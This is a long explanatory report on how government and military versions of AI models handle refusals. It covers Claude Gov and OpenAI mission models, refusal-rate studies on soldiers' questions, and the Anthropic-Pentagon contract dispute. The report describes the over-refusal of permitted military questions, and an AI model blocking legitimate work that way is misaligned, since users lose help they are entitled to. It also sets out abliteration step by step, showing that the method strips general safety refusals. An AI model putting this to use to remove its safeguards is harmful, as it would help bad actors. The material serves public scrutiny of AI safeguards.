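Most refusals come from training. After a model has learned to write from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on sample conversations, some of which show it politely declining a harmful request. Developers also run filters, separate programs that check what the user types or what the model writes and can block either. The organization that deploys the model can add a system prompt, standing instructions that come before every conversation and may rule out whole subjects.

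An agency can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and whoever hosts the model can switch off a filter. A trained refusal is harder to remove because it is part of the model's weights.

Trained refusals are also crude. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), they depend little on what a request says, beyond a rough signal that it is harmful, and they reduce to a few stock replies. A poisoner and an officer planning an evacuation could ask nearly the same question about how a nerve agent spreads through a building, and a public chatbot can't check who is asking. Training for more caution can make this worse. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), researchers rewrote the answers in influential training examples for OLMo 2, a small open model, to strengthen its refusals. The model then refused more harmful requests in several safety tests, but also more harmless ones.

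In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government cited the episode repeatedly in its case against Anthropic, but the public account does not include the refused prompts. The refusals probably occurred because public health staff routinely write about pathogens and toxins, subjects on which developers want public chatbots to be careful. Anthropic helped to fix the problem and later told the Pentagon that it was "almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or disliked the solution.

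According to a summary of the government's case in Lawfare, a website on national security law, officials feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to serve its own moral views, and that these could endanger troops and civilians. The CDC discovered the refusals only by running into them, which is a fair reason for an agency to test a model before relying on it. But the refusals came from a product for the general public, so they are weak evidence of anything hidden in the military version. An anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that nothing could replace commercial Claude for "serious scientific work."

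### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, when agencies were already using them. The models can run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic improved the models' understanding of intelligence documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data.

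| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model declines requests that Anthropic considers harmful | The model declines less often when the work involves classified documents, military operations or threat analysis |
| Filters | Programs detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | One program records a risk score for each prompt; it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
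| Usage policy | The full set of bans | Fewer bans; those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remain |

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says only that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In its lawsuit nine months later, Anthropic said they also refuse less when dealing with military operations and threat analysis. It may have changed the models in between. By then it also had a reason to stress how accommodating it had been, since the Pentagon was accusing it of obstruction.

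There is a good case for government models refusing fewer requests that involve classified documents. A member of the public who pastes a Secret report into a chatbot probably should not have it, whereas everyone with an account on a Secret network has clearance to read such reports. But a clearance doesn't show that the work is lawful, since an analyst who wants to profile the residents of an American county would also have one.

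The monitor does little to close that gap. A risk score could alert someone to a suspicious series of prompts, but the court did not say who reads the scores, or whether anyone does. Of the three protections on Claude Gov, therefore, only the model's remaining refusals can stop a prohibited request when an officer makes it.

In an earlier account, Anthropic had more control than in the court's version. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a newsletter post from the first days of the dispute, that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. He relied partly on private sources. The court's version deserves more weight because it rests on a sworn declaration that the government did not rebut. In both accounts, Claude Gov kept some trained refusals.

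### The other government versions

OpenAI has used several names for its government versions. ChatGPT Gov, launched in January 2025, changed the hosting by letting agencies run ChatGPT inside their own Microsoft cloud. The Pentagon promised that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, would offer a "familiar commercial experience" that it had "tailored to warfighter needs". The features Vincent listed, such as file handling and custom chatbots, tailor the product but don't show how often the model refuses requests.

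Gemini for Government and Grok for Government look similar from the outside. Google and SpaceX may also have retrained their models, but neither has publicly claimed, as Anthropic has, that its government version refuses less.

Refusals may not matter much to most of GenAI.mil's users. A sergeant who fills in travel forms or summarizes a policy memo rarely asks for anything a commercial model would decline. Refusals matter more to people who plan operations, analyze threats or treat chemical casualties.

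### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Among other things, it required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not list the kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

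OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase before signing.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages it received were labeled as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, suggested "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow at some point. Finally, a Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

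A separate page shows that both sides signed off on version P00003 on 6 February 2026. That fits OpenAI's account if the text it signed had the same number as the draft but different wording. It also fits the lawyer's first answer. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because the word "active" would be accurate even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase. Either side could settle the matter by publishing the signed text.

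Even by OpenAI's account, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February for classified networks keeps the heading on testing and refining mission models, although the government redacted all the text under it. OpenAI apparently agreed to adapt models for the Pentagon, whatever standard it accepted for refusals.

The day after signing, OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also said it was unwilling to "remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, thinks minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards, which would contradict that promise. But a company can train a model to refuse help with fraud or nerve gas and also train it to answer questions about artillery. Such a model would have safety training but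 seldom refuse an officer, so OpenAI's statement doesn't establish how often its models refuse military requests.

OpenAI added that other developers had "reduced or removed" guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov's guardrails can fairly be called reduced, but not removed.

### How often models refuse military requests

Two teams published measurements in 2026 and got opposite results. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

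The team searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a second model judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The team counted blank replies separately because it assumed a filter had blocked the exchange.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded or left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
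| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

A Chinese model answered the American soldiers' questions more often than any other commercial model. OpenAI's models refused nearly all of them, which may help explain why the Pentagon raised refusal rates with OpenAI. Evasions could be more dangerous than refusals, because a soldier who gets a vague answer may not realize that the model left something out. The method probably undercounts evasions, because it counts a vague reply as an answer unless the reply contains a stock phrase.

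*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), funded partly by the US Office of Naval Research, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on passages about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks what limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions, and most of the models refused none.

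GPT-5 Mini was in both tests. It refused none of the questions from the rulebooks and 94.7% of those from the veterans.

The choice of questions explains most of this gap. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for questions that models would refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violent wording to avoid refusals. Picking the correct rule from three options is also a different task from helping someone carry out an operation. The refusal rate in a normal working day probably lies between the two results, but neither team measured it. The companies have since released newer models.

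Even in the milder test, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some refusals, but wrong answers were a bigger problem. The weakest model got about a fifth of the questions wrong and the best about one in twenty, so a model that always answers may still mislead an officer about the law.

### What else changes when refusals go

FitzGerald and colleagues also tried to remove refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, which they had built by training one of OpenAI's open models on military material. That training had barely changed the refusal rate. OpenAI's model refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner refused 96.7%.

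They then used abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights directly. It starts from the observation that a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads, differs in a consistent way between requests it refuses and requests it answers. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average its internal activity for each set.
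2. Subtract one average from the other. The result, r, is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly marks "refuse this".
3. Scale r to length one, written r̂, and change each weight matrix W that adds to the model's internal activity to W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. This removes the part of the matrix's output that points along r̂.

The team varied the strength of the edit and measured what the model lost.

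| Veterans' questions answered | General harmful requests refused | Change in score on military tasks | Change in score on a truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | 49% | −4.8% | −13.9% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

A moderate edit had little effect on the model's performance on military tasks but caused a much larger loss on the truthfulness test, which uses popular misconceptions. At the strongest settings, the model also became worse at the work the army wanted it to do. FitzGerald and colleagues found that it reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

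The second column shows how the edit affected refusals of harmful requests unrelated to the military. FitzGerald and colleagues used these refusals to tune the edit and did not present them as a safety result. Military and general refusals fell together, and by the time the model answered 93% of the soldiers' questions, it also complied with about 90% of the general harmful requests. This was almost unavoidable, because the method derives the direction r from those general requests.

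FitzGerald and colleagues don't want that outcome. They argue that military models should lose only the refusals that interfere with a mission and should keep others, such as those that protect personal information. In the long term, they propose training a military model from an earlier stage, without the examples that teach it to refuse military questions. This approach is plausible, and their company makes this kind of product.

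A large developer would more likely use further training than abliteration, and could reward a model in the same run for answering an artillery question and for refusing to help a fraudster. Further training is more precise, but it can also have side effects. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggests that later training easily overwrites refusals because a model learns them as a narrow special case. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that training a model to be more agreeable weakened its refusals when users pressed it, although a corrective method recovered part of the loss in some runs. Neither paper studied military models.

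Nobody outside the government and its suppliers can run these tests on the classified versions. FitzGerald and colleagues tested Claude through its commercial service, which does not offer Claude Gov. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no scores with that announcement, and models can pass the same tests with different scores. The Pentagon has not published the results of its own tests either. If Anthropic's training for classified work also made Claude Gov more willing to help with unrelated crimes, the public would have no way to find out.

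## Limits on military use and whether they can be enforced

A government version of a model may refuse very little that a cleared officer asks of it, so the limits in the developer's contract matter more than they do for the public version. The companies describe those limits in much the same way, saying the military may not use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons. But the contracts differ a good deal in the exceptions they allow and in how likely the developer is to learn of a breach.

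| Company | Stated limits on Pentagon use | What narrows them | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the Pentagon dropped it | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | No exception is publicly known | The Pentagon; Anthropic can't see how officers use the model |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons; no high-stakes automated decisions | Much of the contract wording applies only where law or Pentagon policy already sets a limit | OpenAI says it can, through its own filters and cleared staff |
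| Google | No domestic mass surveillance; no autonomous weapons, including target selection | An exception for "appropriate human oversight and control" | Not public |
| xAI | None announced | It accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms | Not public |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | None announced for classified work | They agreed to "lawful operational use" | Not public |

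The description of Google's terms comes from a BBC report that Derricke Dennis summarized for Military.com. The reported wording is ambiguous, so the exception for human oversight might cover surveillance as well as weapons.

The word "appropriate" had already caused trouble in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, under secretary Emil Michael wanted a clause letting the department keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this was a loophole, because the department would decide what was appropriate. Mowshowitz grants that there could be a good reason not to have an override, since an enemy might find a way to use it.

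### The any-lawful-use clause

In the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition until 8 July to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

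Pentagon negotiators made the same demand before the memorandum. In autumn 2025 they told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the company accepted "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and subcontractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

A clause permitting any lawful use changes what a developer can object to, though it doesn't make any illegal use legal. If the contract contains a use limit, the developer can claim a breach when the military violates it, even if the use is lawful. With only the clause, the developer has to show that the use was illegal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually have decided whether it was legal before anyone outside hears of it.

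The Pentagon has a serious case for the clause. A commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work during it, and shouldn't have to remember which uses each supplier has banned. Congress, the courts and voters can hold the department to account, whereas a developer's policy staff is unelected. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*.

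This argument depends on how strict the law is. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told a hearing in early 2026 that Congress had given the department "really no law" on AI, and blamed both parties. "Lawful" is a demanding standard for attacking a hospital, because the law of war has detailed rules on it, but a weak one for buying Americans' location records or letting software pick targets, the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise.

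Hegseth's memorandum could also weaken the Pentagon's internal rules. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model doesn't behave as its makers and users intend. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the possible blockers. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive, not a statute, so the board could waive it, though Hegseth didn't single it out.

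### How OpenAI's contract limits weapons

OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and then tried to write limits on that use. It published the main passages on 28 February 2026 and an addition on 2 March, so outsiders can examine its wording more closely than any other developer's.

Under the February text, the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" means a model could still direct weapons under human supervision. Because the ban applies only where other rules already require human control, it adds no new restriction. OpenAI's limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a human's approval.

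The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last updated in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", as well as a review process and rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the department uses one. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department has never clearly defined "appropriate levels". According to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, there is also no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

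The directive requires human "judgment," while OpenAI's contract refers to human "control." A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive therefore never triggers the contract's ban, which depends on control. That argument would be strained, but such differences in wording often decide contract disputes.

OpenAI says its limits would survive a change of policy because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Almost every legal opinion Mowshowitz saw rejected this, though he thinks there is a case that the 2023 version of the directive would still apply, because the contract cites it by date. But that date appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI therefore has a decent argument for keeping the 2023 testing standard, but a poor one for keeping the 2023 standard for human judgment.

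The policy is already changing. Michael told senators on 19 May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, and that he expected such rules to change more often than in the past (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). On 5 June President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (CADE, *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*). It also requires a yearly review of key guidance (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Dennis was still citing the 2023 phrase as current policy in late 2026.

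In April the Pentagon had also revised its manual on choosing targets, without announcing it. The new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous ones, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may well describe current practice, but the limits in OpenAI's contract would change if the policy did.

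### How OpenAI's contract limits surveillance

OpenAI's February wording on surveillance was weak. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so almost any constraint might have satisfied it.

The March addition is much better. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the department's understanding that this covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought. Neither sentence contains the word "mass", so on its face the ban covers surveillance of even one American. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is narrower in that respect. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

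Brad Carson, the former Army under secretary, thought the new language was stricter than current law, which lets intelligence agencies freely analyze commercial databases about Americans. But he also showed how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States, which gives "surveillance" a technical meaning related to intercepting communications. The lawyer could argue that analyzing data the department has lawfully bought isn't surveillance. Carson also noticed that the contract states what "the Department understands" instead of prohibiting the conduct, and he suspected that a lawyer would exploit that wording.

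The word "intentionally" creates a different gap by leaving out information about Americans that the system gathers by accident while an analyst is looking for foreigners. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

### Two uses that turn on a few words

Carson gives the example of an analyst who uses the model once to search records the Pentagon bought from data brokers for people who went to a certain mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.

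OpenAI would say that the March wording forbids this because it mentions commercially acquired data. Carson's hostile lawyer would answer that a single search with no named target is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", since both words imply watching over time. That argument would fail if the analyst ran the same search every Friday, so OpenAI's limit could depend on whether a search is repeated.

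Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would cover a search of a whole city's records for a few people only if the search counted as "mass". It looks like mass surveillance, but the term has no standard meaning in American law and Anthropic's contract is not public. A contract that allowed any lawful use, with no further limits, would permit the search unless a law prohibited it.

Suppose a model in a Secret data center reads radar and drone reports, picks out vehicles to attack and sends their positions to a swarm of armed drones. An officer watches on a screen and has 20 seconds to cancel each strike.

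The Pentagon could say that the model isn't acting "independently", and that 20 seconds allows an appropriate level of judgment. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, and that its agreement allows only cloud deployment. But these drones receive their targets over a network. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the restriction to the cloud made no difference, because the model would always run there. The restriction has some value, because an enemy can jam the link and a drone with no model aboard then loses its guidance, but it doesn't cover this case.

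Anthropic's ban might not cover it either. Mowshowitz describes the ban as covering autonomous weapons without a human "in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and the officer is arguably part of that sequence. The Pentagon could make the same argument under Google's exception for appropriate oversight. If the Pentagon removed the officer, Anthropic's ban would clearly apply, but OpenAI's would apply only if Pentagon policy at the time required human control.

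### What a developer can do about a breach

Even a clear limit needs someone who can notice a breach and act on it. Anthropic relied on the contract alone, while OpenAI claims it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke it, but doing so has become riskier since OpenAI signed. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations interprets this as referring to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). A developer that withdrew over one breach could lose its other national security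 work, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk suggests that it might face further penalties.

The developer also could not switch the model off on its own. Under NSPM-11, companies need federal approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the government has fielded, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). The rule makes sense from a soldier's point of view, but it also means the government could have a say in whether a supplier stops a use that the government itself has approved.

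OpenAI's filters might prevent a breach. They include classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a forbidden use. Classifiers should be better at catching surveillance than targeting, because watching a whole population takes thousands of similar requests, and a program could notice the pattern even if each request looked harmless. A single request to rank a list of vehicles contains no such pattern. A phone's identification number also doesn't reveal whether its owner is American.

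The any-lawful-use clause may also restrict what the filters can block. Mowshowitz reports, without endorsing it, a belief on both sides of the Anthropic negotiations that once a contract contains the clause, a developer may not build its filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests unless the contract bans them separately. If that is right, OpenAI's filters can be no stricter than its contract, and the loopholes Carson describes apply to the filters too. OpenAI says in its announcement that it has "full discretion" over the filters, but the contract passages it published don't include that assurance. A stricter filter might also count as degrading a fielded system under NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the contract.

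Hosting the model only in the cloud lets the filters run beside it, but gives OpenAI no control over where the answers go afterwards.

Staff with security clearances can see information that a filter lacks, such as which unit is asking and what the operation is for. But an engineer who saw a breach on a classified network could not describe it to reporters or uncleared colleagues, and would probably have to report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee. OpenAI has not explained whether its staff "in the loop" could stop a use they objected to.

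OpenAI's claim that it can independently verify its limits is therefore the hardest of its claims to fully believe. To verify them, the company would have to read its filters' results on a network that the government controls, and then find out what officers did with the answers. Sworn evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit showed that Anthropic could see little of how Claude Gov was used. OpenAI's account hasn't been tested that way.

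### How Microsoft found a breach

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. The company announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had cut the unit off from certain cloud storage and AI services.

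Microsoft did not examine the recordings because, as Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, it doesn't open customers' content in such an investigation. It searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages instead. These showed how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

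A supplier can enforce a use limit against a military customer without reading the customer's data. Billing records show how much a customer uses and where, and a large enough change might indicate that the work has expanded beyond paperwork. But Microsoft knew what to look for only because people had talked to reporters.

Enforcement ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but may not have ended the surveillance itself. The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's report, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*, cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper.

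An American developer would find it harder to follow Microsoft's example with its own government. A source who described how a model was used on a Secret network would risk prison, so the press might never learn of it. Microsoft kept the rest of its Israeli business, including cybersecurity work, whereas the Pentagon had threatened to exclude Anthropic from the whole defense market. Pentagon staff could also switch to another model within the same portal or software, which would take much less effort than moving an archive of phone calls to a new cloud.

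### Attempts to settle the limits by rule

In March 2026, GSA, the civilian government's buying agency, drafted its own version of the any-lawful-use clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies. Companies objected strongly.

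GSA narrowed its proposed clause in June. The revised draft limits the license to the work described in the contract and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A civilian agency could hardly use it to demand a version with the refusals removed. The draft would also assign separate duties to the model's developer, the company that hosts it, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished product. GSA took comments until August. The draft does not require the Pentagon to drop its own clause, but it shows that suppliers acting together could get a government buyer to narrow one.

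Senator Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would ban the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without human authorization", spying on Americans with AI, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill's own wording is softer. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, quotes it as forbidding such killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". That is almost the directive's phrase, and making it law wouldn't make it clearer. But it would stop the Pentagon from dropping the requirement on its own, which would still help a company such as OpenAI whose limits depend on Pentagon policy.

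Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June went further. It would prohibit the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI to choose nuclear targets (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). In July members of both parties proposed a more practical rule that would require commanders, for five years, to check every AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI, with an exemption for missile defense (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). An officer or auditor can tell whether someone made that check much more easily than whether someone used "appropriate" judgment.

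The proposal most likely to become law is part of the annual defense authorization bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang notes that it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out much of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The text would also bar AI from ever deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

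Those records would give government inspectors the evidence that developers lack. But the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, so limits on purchased data would still be left mostly to contracts. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update its directive and would set up a program to report and track AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

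OpenAI supports legislation on these subjects, but in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses the company wanted Congress to restrict. The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate has not taken up its own bill since a vote to begin debate failed that month, and committee staff are negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the new Democratic majorities start again, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

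## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress has not yet decided what the military may do with AI. Anthropic, the one developer that kept insisting on its own limits, has spent most of 2026 in court. Its two lawsuits made public private emails, sworn statements and an internal Pentagon memorandum. The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the two sides contested few of the facts in it.

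### The negotiations

Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare had applied to the Pentagon since it began using Claude in 2024. According to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

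From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei argued mostly on technical grounds, writing that Anthropic's training and testing showed Claude wasn't safe for either use. On 15 January he said his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

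Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models would not remove that objection, so the Pentagon could fairly doubt that they would ever have satisfied the company. Anthropic left some room for change on weapons, where it spoke of what Claude could do reliably at present, but less on surveillance, where it objected that the law had not caught up with AI.

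Both sides argued their case in public. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In his January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. In their emails, each man complained about the "noise" in the press.

### The deadline and the two posts

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. Heck later described the meeting under oath, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

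He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses" and described two possible penalties. The department might designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are inconsistent, because the department would be calling the same company both a danger and indispensable.

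Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

President Trump answered on his social network, Truth Social, at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that time.

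A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that nobody who does business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have made Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, choose between Anthropic and the military.

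Civilian agencies started to comply within hours. GSA pulled Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for federal staff, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was dropping it too, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools.

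The orders also affected Anthropic's business with private companies. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic made this estimate as a plaintiff, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. But a court order had suspended the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what their effect would have been.

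### Two designations and an unfinished deal

On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed. The next day, Hegseth signed formal determinations against the company under two laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March.

That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum.

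Michael's email makes sense if the designation was meant as leverage, since a negotiator can threaten and bargain at once. But both laws allow a designation only when it is necessary to protect national security by reducing a supply chain risk, not to gain leverage.

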